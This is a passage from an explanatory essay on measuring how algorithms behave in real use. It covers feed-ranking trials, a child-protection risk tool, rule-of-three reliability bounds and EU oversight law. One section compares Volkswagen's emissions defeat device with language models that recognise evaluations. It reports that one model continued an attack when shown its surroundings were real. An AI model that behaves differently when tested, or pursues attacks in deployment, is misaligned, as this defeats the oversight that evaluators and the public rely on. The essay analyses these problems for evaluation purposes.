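Jobs in lumber yards and supermarkets require different skills, so part of the skew might reflect who is qualified. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann repeated the experiment in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), using pairs of jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women, such as delivering for Domino's and for Instacart. They again found a skew on Facebook, matching the existing workforces, but none on LinkedIn. Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a case with the US Justice Department in 2022 and began changing how it delivers housing advertisements in 2023, so the 2019 percentages are not a guide to current delivery.

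These studies are stronger evidence of causation than the hotline data because the researchers chose the inputs and varied one thing at a time. But they measured only who saw each advertisement, not whether anyone missed a job as a result.

### Studying how organisations use predictions

Liu and colleagues propose an "implementation science" of automated decision systems, which would study how organisations put these tools to use. They borrow the term from health care and education, where it refers to studying how organisations adopt and sustain a practice. They describe two programs with almost the same statistical task. One predicts whether a defendant will offend again after release, and the other whether a patient will return to hospital after discharge. The judge sees the score before deciding and may keep the defendant in jail, while the hospital sees it after the patient has left and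 may offer extra care. Equally accurate predictions can therefore have very different consequences.

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, argue that a prediction can affect people only by changing a decision. They recommend measuring how often the tool changes what staff do separately from how much good the changed decisions do. Suppose a sepsis tool flags 100 patients, and earlier treatment would save one in 20 of them. If the alerts lead doctors to treat all 100 earlier, they save five lives. If doctors were already about to treat 80 of them, the alerts save only one life, even though the tool's AUROC is the same.

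This separation also helps an organisation decide what to fix. If staff ignore a useful score, the organisation can change how and when they see it. If they act on the score but the action does not help, a more accurate score will not help either. A staff shortage can cause either problem. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health service that did well in a pilot but failed in a larger trial, because the organisation had too few staff to respond promptly to so many patients at once.

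So far the proposal is mostly a list of things to examine, without showing which matter most. Of the four sepsis sites, the new program did worse at Michigan and Oregon. Both are large teaching hospitals, and their patients stayed longer, developed sepsis more often, and developed it later. With only four sites and that many differences, nobody can tell which difference lowered the accuracy. Kitchin's comparative case studies have the same weakness unless they cover many sites or researchers can vary one condition themselves.

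### Comparisons that ordinary use does not provide

When a scoring tool works as designed, two families with identical records always get the same score, so researchers never see how staff would have treated one of them with a different score. Raji and colleagues describe this as a violation of overlap, the requirement that similar cases sometimes receive different treatment. Researchers can compare cases from before and after a tool was introduced, but other things may have changed at the same time. Allegheny's glitch did give different scores to families with similar records, but it could erase history only for families that had one.

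Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded factors. Cheng and Chouldechova could adjust for the type of allegation but not for the caller's tone or background noise, which may have influenced both who handled a report and what that person decided. Liu and colleagues warn that researchers cannot tell from the data whether such a hidden factor exists. Researchers can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn their result and judge whether that is plausible.

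Some outcomes can't be observed because of the decisions being studied. After Allegheny introduced its tool, investigators opened new cases for 21% of the reports they looked into, up from 18%. Call workers screened in about 45% of reports in both periods, so new cases rose from about 81 to 95 per 1,000 reports. Workers may have become better at choosing which families to investigate, or investigators may have become readier to open a case. Investigators didn't visit the families in the roughly 550 reports per 1,000 that were screened out, so nobody knows how many of those families needed help in either period.

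Researchers can count a successful sepsis alert as a false alarm. If the alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before the patient's organs begin to fail, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis. To recognise the alert as a success, researchers would need to know the outcomes of similar patients whose doctors receive no alert, but a hospital that leaves its alerts on for everybody has no such patients.

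## Randomised experiments on systems in use

A hospital could create that comparison by randomly assigning each new patient to one of two groups and showing sepsis alerts for only one group. The groups would differ only by chance in age, illness, doctor and any unrecorded factors, and those differences would shrink as the groups grew.

Write *Y*(1) for what would happen to a patient with the alerts on, and *Y*(0) for what would happen with them off. The effect on that patient is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), which nobody can observe because each patient gets only one of the two. When staff choose who gets the tool, the difference between the groups has two parts:

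observed difference = average effect on those who got the tool + difference the groups would have shown anyway.

Assigning people to groups by coin toss makes the other differences between the groups zero on average, so the observed difference in outcomes estimates the effect. Researchers don't have to read the code or know which other factors matter.

Researchers must compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, including people who ignored their assignment, because those people are not a random selection. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat estimate. Researchers must also specify the comparison condition that *Y*(0) refers to. A social media feed must put posts in some order, so a trial can only compare one ordering with another, and the result applies only to those two orderings.

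### Facebook's feed in the 2020 election

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of ordering posts on Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some consenting American adults got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept the platforms' usual ranked feed. University researchers ran the trial with Meta, which owns both platforms.

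Users given the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. On Facebook, their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from politically opposed sources also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%.

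The surveys detected no difference in knowledge of the news, turnout or polarization, including affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other). According to the article's abstract, the platforms' algorithms might not be the main cause of trends such as growing polarization. Guess made a narrower claim in a statement from Princeton SPIA (2023), saying that ranking shapes people's experience on the platforms but that the team had found limited evidence that it affects their politics elsewhere.

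A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the ranked feed had changed. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to it, known as "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The 2023 article had not reported these changes.

### What the emergency measures did

Only some of the 63 measures are publicly known. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve from a leaked memo that Jackson wrote with other staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. Some measures demoted posts according to the software's estimate of how likely they were to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely to be incitement lost 60% of its distribution. Others demoted posts with keywords about voter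 fraud, or publishers with a low score for news quality.

Meta switched off the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and the proportional demotions in early December, then brought both back after the attack on 6 January. The comparison feed therefore changed at least twice during the three-month trial.

This does not bias the trial in the usual sense, because users were still in one group or the other by chance on every day of it. But it changes what the result is about. If version *k* of the ranked feed ran for a share *w*ₖ of the trial and had effect *τ*ₖ on what people saw, the trial estimates the average

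*τ* = Σ *w*ₖ*τ*ₖ.

Suppose the ordinary feed cut untrustworthy content by 20% for half the trial, and another version cut it by 60% for the other half. A reported average of 40% would be correct, but neither version had that effect, and a reader who wants to know what the ordinary feed does needs the 20% figure.

### How much of the result was temporary

Bagchi and colleagues tried to measure the change with another Meta dataset, which counts how often users viewed links to news articles. They classified more than a thousand news sources by ratings for factual reporting. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year around the trial.

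In the 2023 trial, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. (The chronological share was therefore 1/0.591, or 1.69, times the ranked share, which is the rise of more than two thirds.) If we set the chronological share at 100, the ranked share was 59.1. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked share by 24% for the whole trial, it would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78, without them. The untrustworthy share would still have been lower in the ranked feed, but by 22% instead of 41%.

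This correction is rough, and the errors in it run both ways:

- The drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the trial, so applying it to the whole period corrects too much.
- The measures probably also cleaned up the chronological feed, because a post that Facebook demotes gets fewer reshares and reaches fewer feeds of either kind. Without them the chronological share would have been above 100, and the gap larger than 22%.
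- False claims may have surged after the election, in which case the measures did more than the 24% suggests.
- The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The trial counted every post from accounts with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted only links to poorly rated news sources.

The dates do not match neatly either. Bagchi and colleagues' period of cleaner news continues through December, when Meta had switched off some of the measures, so other measures or the news itself must account for part of it. The feed may also have changed before election day. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) attributes the slow spread of misinformation partly to periods of aggressive moderation ahead of the election. Iyer reports its finding that views of the most widely shared misinformation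 fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the vote.

### The reply, and what is left

Jackson reports that the researchers behind the 2023 article stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta made them sound. They had some grounds for this, because the article warned, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge, that the results might have been different with a different ranking system. But that warning did not tell readers that the system had changed during the trial. A later paper, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, says that none of the partnership's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

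Nothing in the letter casts doubt on the random assignment, so the comparison of what people saw in those three months is still valid. The claim that Facebook's ranking generally protects users from untrustworthy sources is much weaker. Going by the rough figures above, the ordinary feed of 2020 would have had an effect in the same direction, but perhaps only half as large.

A narrower finding on polarization still holds. Among people already using that autumn's ranked feed, three months of a chronological feed made no detectable difference to polarization. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that the emergency measures might explain some of the other results too, but they offer no evidence that the ordinary feed would have changed anyone's attitudes.

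Even without the emergency measures, the trial could not have shown what Facebook would be like if everyone's feed were chronological. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that the chronological feeds still carried posts that other people had found through the ranked feed and reshared. Years of recommendations may also have shaped whom the participants followed, and reordering the feed does not undo that.

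Other trials from the same partnership also found little effect on attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a trial with 23,377 participants, in which cutting the treatment group's exposure to like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Another trial removed reshared posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen group. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effects of removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election. These results agree, but they are not independent, because they all come from one company's platforms during one election. The like-minded trial also ran on the same dates as the feed trial, so both compared their treatments with the same changing feed.

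### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run a trial without the company's help. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Before the trial, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second.

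| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The changes are in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they started with. All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither switch affected polarization or which party people supported.

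To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but 11% in the ranked ones. Political activists supplied 22% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 27% in the ranked ones. People who were switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched.

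A chronological feed is a different treatment for someone who has spent years on the ranked feed than for someone who has not. This could explain why the Facebook trial, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect. If the effect of a ranked feed persists through the accounts it led people to follow, most of that effect will remain after the ranking is removed. Nobody has yet tested this by switching the algorithm on for Facebook users who have never had it.

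The asymmetry on X has a weakness as evidence, because the experiment randomised who switched feeds but participants had chosen the feed they started with. People who seek out a chronological feed may care more about controlling what they see, and might react more strongly when they lose that control. The difference between switching the algorithm on and off persisted after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but unrecorded traits could still explain it. The evidence on switching the algorithm on also comes from only about 1,200 people.

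### Changing one thing in a feed

Some researchers have written their own ranking programs instead of testing a platform's. In one independent trial on X, which Gauthier and colleagues also discuss, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the ranked feed, and this did change affective polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used an extension to test five ranking programs on Facebook, X and Reddit, four of them designed to reduce polarization. According to its subtitle, the result was less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement".

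These trials do not necessarily contradict those that found no effect on polarization, because they tested a different intervention. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility, which might calm people down, but increased untrustworthy content, which might do the opposite. Such effects can cancel out, leaving a total effect near zero. The re-ranking on X targeted one kind of post, so its effect is easier to attribute, but no platform runs the feed it produced. The result shows that the order of posts can influence polarization, but not whether X's own ordering does.

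### Medical advice from a chatbot

A feed relies on what users have done before, whereas a chatbot depends on what they type at the time. In a trial first posted in 2025, Bean and colleagues tested how this affects medical advice. They gave members of the public written descriptions of medical situations and asked which condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants, chosen at random, could consult a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

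When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models usually named a relevant condition. People who consulted the same models named one much less often, and did no better than the control group.

Information was lost in both directions between users and the model. Users often left out symptoms that the model needed. Patients do this with doctors too, but a doctor knows which questions to ask. When the model did mention the right condition, often along with others, users frequently left it out of their answer. These losses multiply. Suppose, hypothetically, that users describe a case well enough for the model to name the condition 80% of the time, and include it in their answer half of those times. Then only 40% of answers benefit, however good the model is at diagnosis.

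A test that compared the models' answers with a doctor's would have missed all this. Such a test measures a model's medical knowledge well, but a person with a headache needs more than knowledge from the system. The models in the trial dated from 2024, and a newer one that asks better questions might lose much less accuracy when people use it. Finding out would take another trial with people, because higher scores on medical exams would not show whether users now supply the missing symptoms.

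### A risk score that workers did not follow

The glitch in Allegheny County produced wrong scores that researchers could study, but it did not assign them at random. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool. For 17 months from November 2020, a large Colorado county used the tool for a random half of the families reported to its child protection service. The trial covered 4,681 children.

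Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Somebody read the new allegation aloud, and then a worker looked the family up in the tool. For families in the tool group, the screen showed each child's score and, as in Douglas County, the probability of removal from home on which the score was based. This probability ranged from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. For families in the control group, the screen showed no score. The tool used past records and did not take the new allegation into account. The teams did not have to consult the tool or follow it, but their notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

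Grimon and Mills measured outcomes using statewide hospital records, which the child protection service did not produce and the tool's developers had not seen. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and emergencies, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the tool group (*p* = 0.046). Teams recorded a score in 73% of cases. If the tool had no effect on the other families, the reduction was about 0.07 standard deviations for those whose scores the teams looked at. Admissions for injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

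That evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The fall in injuries could be chance (*p* = 0.068), and none of the six kinds of visit fell significantly on its own at the usual 5% level. Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, although several other methods gave similar results. The average also depends on rather few children. The tool group had about 20 fewer children in the worst 1% for harm, where index scores ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If each of those 20 would otherwise have scored 5 standard deviations above the mean, they would account for most of the difference between the groups.

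The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and in both groups children with high scores were about as likely to be investigated as children with low scores. The result therefore can't be explained by workers investigating more of the children with high scores.

The tool changed which children workers chose to investigate at a given score. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the tool group, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The coin toss meant that the two groups of families started out alike, and investigators had visited none of these children at that point, so the most likely reason is that teams with the tool were better at identifying children who would be safe without a visit. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11% of the children in the tool group and 6% in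 the control group, although nobody had told them the scores.

Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers in Douglas County rarely changed a decision to match the score. Decisions did not follow the scores in the larger trial either, yet the children's outcomes improved. A score can affect a decision without making it more likely to match the score, so researchers can't measure a tool's influence by counting how often decisions match its scores.

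How the score helped is less certain. Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody in their notes and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score summed up the family's history, workers could spend their time on what had changed since. A team that sees a score of 18, for example, might ask whether today's report is more of the same or something worse. The differences in wording were small, about 4 percentage points each. Seeing any number, high or low, may also have prompted workers to think about the family's history.

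The trial is also relevant to whether a county should require investigation above some score, as Allegheny did. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whose cases workers did not investigate went on to suffer harm 0.6 standard deviations above the average, so a mandatory rule might have protected some of them. When workers had the tool, the figure was only 0.1. Workers who were free to ignore the score had already found most of the children whom the rule would have caught. Grimon and Mills also argue that workers with the tool do better than the algorithm would alone. But the algorithm alone did not decide any family's case, and when the researchers simulated such decisions, the difference in harm was not statistically significant.

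### A coding error in the coin toss

In the Colorado trial, the program that assigned families to groups had bugs. In the first months it overwrote some families' assignments, and Grimon and Mills had to leave out 238 children whose group they could no longer establish. In March 2021 the partner organisation that ran the program tried to fix the problem but introduced new errors.

The program was supposed to toss one coin per household, which it identified by the mother. Where the records listed no mother, the new version tossed a coin for each child. It also put the whole family in the tool group if any of the children belonged there. Three such siblings could therefore end up in the control group only if all three tosses came out that way, with a probability of

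½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

instead of ½. The tool group got too many large families, and a simple comparison would have mixed up the effect of the tool with the effect of having many siblings. But among families with the same number of children, chance still decided, so Grimon and Mills could repair the comparison by adjusting for family size. They could do this only because they knew exactly what the bug was.

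In another error, the statistics software mishandled variables that shared a name. As a result, earlier versions of the paper reported highly significant evidence that the tool had narrowed health gaps between groups of children, such as girls and boys. In the corrected version, the estimated gaps still shrink by 50% to 80%, but the reductions are no longer statistically significant.

### One version, one place, one period

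Douglas County, also in Colorado, tested a similar tool from the same developers, but that trial could not establish whether children were better off. According to Grimon and Mills, the pandemic disrupted the trial, and the county randomly assigned the tool to each day's team instead of to each family. A family reported more than once could have its case decided with the tool one time and without it the next, which makes any lasting difference between the groups harder to detect. The two trials don't conflict, but the evidence for a benefit to children comes from one county. That evidence is about the procedure as much as the formula, since the teams heard the allegation first, discussed it together and could ignore the score. Nobody has tested the same software with the score shown to one hurried worker at the start of a call.

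Timing may matter even more for social media. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated the effect of a chronological feed month by month and found that its direction varied. The feed increased engagement in about a third of the months, whereas the trials on Facebook and X found that it reduced engagement or made no clear difference. These are estimates of what would have happened, not results of a new trial, but they are a reason to distrust general claims based on a trial run in a single autumn or summer.

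Repeating a trial usually requires the operator's agreement. In 2020, Meta gave its research partners a large sample and switched participants' feeds itself, and in return it had a say in the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous but said that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence" of the researchers. Jackson writes that there was no such partnership for the 2024 election. Gauthier and colleagues did not depend on the operator, but they had a smaller sample and had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used. They also could not tell whether X changed its algorithm during the seven weeks.

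Guess and colleagues registered their plans before the trial so that they could not be accused of choosing their outcomes afterwards. As Bagchi and colleagues observe, platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, before or after making them. A company that knew when researchers were watching could improve its feed for that period, although there is no sign that Meta introduced the election measures for that reason. In 2024 the dates of most of the 63 measures were still secret. Anyone with those dates and the trial's data could calculate what each feed showed people before and after every change, because the assignment was random throughout.

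## How much operation must be observed, and who can observe it

The Colorado trial followed 4,681 children, and most of its result may have come from about 20 of them. Measuring how often a rare event happens takes a lot of observation, and estimating the probability of an event nobody has seen is even harder. In the 1990s, surgeons who had taken up keyhole surgery claimed series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that complications are still possible after a series without any, and recommended a simple formula for the largest risk consistent with such a series.

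### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and one failure does not make another more or less likely. The probability of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

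*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system ten million times a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million runs without a failure, as many runs as the public makes in three days.

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the formula 3/*n* for *n* above 30. For smaller samples it is better to solve the equation exactly, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* does. For ten clean runs, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, while the formula gives 30%.

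The bound is an upper limit, though people sometimes treat it as an estimate. A system with 10,000 clean runs may have no faults. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in medicine. When a side effect first turns up after a drug goes on sale, drug-safety staff use the rule to decide how common to call it. If none of 3,000 trial patients had it, they would put it at up to 1 in 1,000, although the true rate may be far lower.

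Adding several bounds together also makes the estimate more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a program has 20 parts, each with 10,000 clean runs. Each part's failure rate has a bound of 0.03%, and adding the 20 bounds gives 0.6%. But the chance that all 20 tests would come out clean depends on the sum of the parts' failure rates, so the proper bound on that sum is still 0.03%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) instead recommends stating what we believed about the risk before the test and updating it, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

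### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) took that approach to the most demanding software, such as flight controls. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

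Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first watch a billion, or about 114,000 years. An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach the same conclusion sooner, but the conclusion then rests mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the system will run that long before the test begins.

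In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached much the same result without using prior beliefs. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would take, on average, 1.14 million years of testing to fail for the first time. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence.

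They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. The table assumes the same target and a test that takes a tenth of a second per input.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not help there.

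Engineers have tried to get round the problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, shared failures among 27 versions of one program were far more common than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can happen even when the teams work separately. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely than average to make another fail. Testing for shared failures also takes too long, because two versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably show no shared failure in a century of operation.

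Finding and correcting bugs brings diminishing returns too. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total running time was about 12 times as long at the 130th failure as at the 40th, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and the bugs that remain cause failures only rarely. A correction can also introduce a new bug, so strictly the count of failure-free hours should start again after each correction. An online service that changes every week never builds up a long record for any one version.

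### Replies to the two papers

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Because quantification is not always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This does not really contradict the 1993 papers, since neither denied that testing can establish modest reliability, which is enough for many programs.

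In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their message still held after almost two decades. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but even a billion simulated hours provide little evidence if the simulator or the program that checks the answers is wrong. They also complained that people credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, when they had said only that there is some limit to what each kind of evidence can support.

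Some engineers took the 1993 arguments as a reason to stop using probabilities for software, and others took them as support for the existing practice of certifying aircraft software by how carefully its makers had worked. Littlewood and Strigini answered that comparing two ways of certifying software requires asking which leads to fewer accidents, and that is a question about probabilities. They suggested treating proofs and careful development as evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate.

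Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program is perfect, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 1,000 runs. After 10,000 clean runs, her doubt falls from 10% to about 1 in 200,000. If the fault she fears would appear only once in a million runs, the same test lowers her doubt only to 9.9%. Testing can therefore remove most of the doubt about a common fault, but confidence that a rare one is absent depends almost entirely on the proof that the program is correct.

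### How many requests would have revealed the routing error

The rule of three applies only to a record without failures, but a language model sometimes fails even when nothing is wrong with the service. An operator therefore has to detect a fault by noticing a drop in the success rate. The routing error at Anthropic affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in early August 2025 and 16% in the worst hour. The company did not publish how much worse the affected answers were, so this example assumes that normal requests succeed 80% of the time and affected ones 40%.

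At 0.8% affected, the average success rate falls by 0.008 × 40, or 0.32 percentage points. At 16%, it falls by 6.4 points. To compare a sample from before the fault with one from after it, each sample needs about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)²/*δ*²

requests, where *p* is the normal success rate and *δ* the fall. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With *p* = 0.8, the top of the fraction is about 2.51, so

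0.8% affected: *n* = 2.51/0.0032² ≈ 245,000
16% affected: *n* = 2.51/0.064² ≈ 610.

The formula treats the two samples as equally variable. Allowing for their difference in variability changes the answers only to 247,000 and 680. A fault that affects 20 times as many requests needs 1/400 as many samples, because *δ* is squared. A 500-problem benchmark had almost no chance of detecting the August fault, and even a single run during the worst hour would probably have missed it.

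A busy service handles 245,000 requests quickly, but a person or a program has to mark each one as a success or a failure. Anthropic's remedy was to develop evaluations that distinguish working servers from broken ones more reliably. Suppose a normal server answers 99% of a new evaluation's questions correctly and an affected server answers 10% correctly. If affected servers answered 0.8% of the questions, about 4,100 questions in each sample would be enough to detect the problem.

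Knowing which server answered each request helps even more. Under the original assumptions, an engineer who sorts results by type of server compares 80% with 40% and needs about 20 requests from each type, while an outsider who cannot see the routing needs 245,000. The outsider's requests must also be independent. Because follow-ups usually went to the same server as the first request, 100 messages in one conversation reveal much less about the routing than 100 messages from different users.

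### The mix of inputs

These calculations assume that the test draws its inputs from real use. The operational profile of a system is the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in use, with how often each occurs. If inputs of type *i* make up a share *w*ᵢ of the total and fail at a rate *f*ᵢ, the overall failure rate is

*F* = Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ.

A program might fail on 1 in 1,000 short requests and 1 in 10 long ones. It would then fail on about 0.2% of a test set in which 1% of requests are long, but on about 2.1% of customers' requests if 20% of those are long. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment, and they noted in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a measurement made in one environment into a measurement for another.

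When testers know the failure rate for each type of input, they can correct for a wrong mix by weighting each rate by that type's true share of use. But they cannot do this for a type they never tried. The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, so a million clean runs without an idle session would have put no upper bound on how often customers encountered it. The mix of inputs can also change after the test, as when a hospital starts to admit sicker patients. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, and may send only an input that occurs once in a billion ordinary requests.

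### Software that behaves differently in a test

An algorithm sometimes behaves differently because it is being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the movement of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Repeating the laboratory test on more cars would not have revealed it.

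Language models can recognise tests too, although nobody wrote a rule telling them to. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. A language model has no specific lines of code for recognising tests, whereas a reader of Volkswagen's code could in principle have found them.

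The rule of three gives an idea of the damage. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other tests are informative, so *n* clean runs give a bound of

3/((1 − *r*)*n*).

If a model passes all 10,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests, only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, or up to 30,000 failures a day at ten million daily uses. If it recognises all the tests, passing them puts no limit on its failure rate in use.

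However, recognising a test may not change what a model does. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model mostly continued its attack, though another model might react more strongly. A model can also mistake a real system for part of a test, so one that is careless only in tests may still do damage outside them.

### What European law opens up

Researchers can study what a system does in practice from its records of real use, but those belong to the operator. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some outsiders a right to such records from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request internal data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October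 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Researchers face easier conditions for getting data that is already public on the platform.

A European researcher could use Article 40 to ask when a platform changed its ranking, which readers of the 2020 Facebook trial had no way to find out. Article 40 gives access to data but does not oblige a platform to assign users to different feeds at random, so anyone who wants to run that kind of trial from inside a platform still needs its consent.

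The EU's AI Act relies more on companies and officials. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, public benefits and medical devices, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lives and to report serious incidents. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of these requirements, so they are only partly in force as of December 2026.

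| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess them and report serious incidents | Applies |
| Providers must monitor high-risk systems after release and report serious incidents | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but of doubtful effect |
| High-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, such as keeping logs | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

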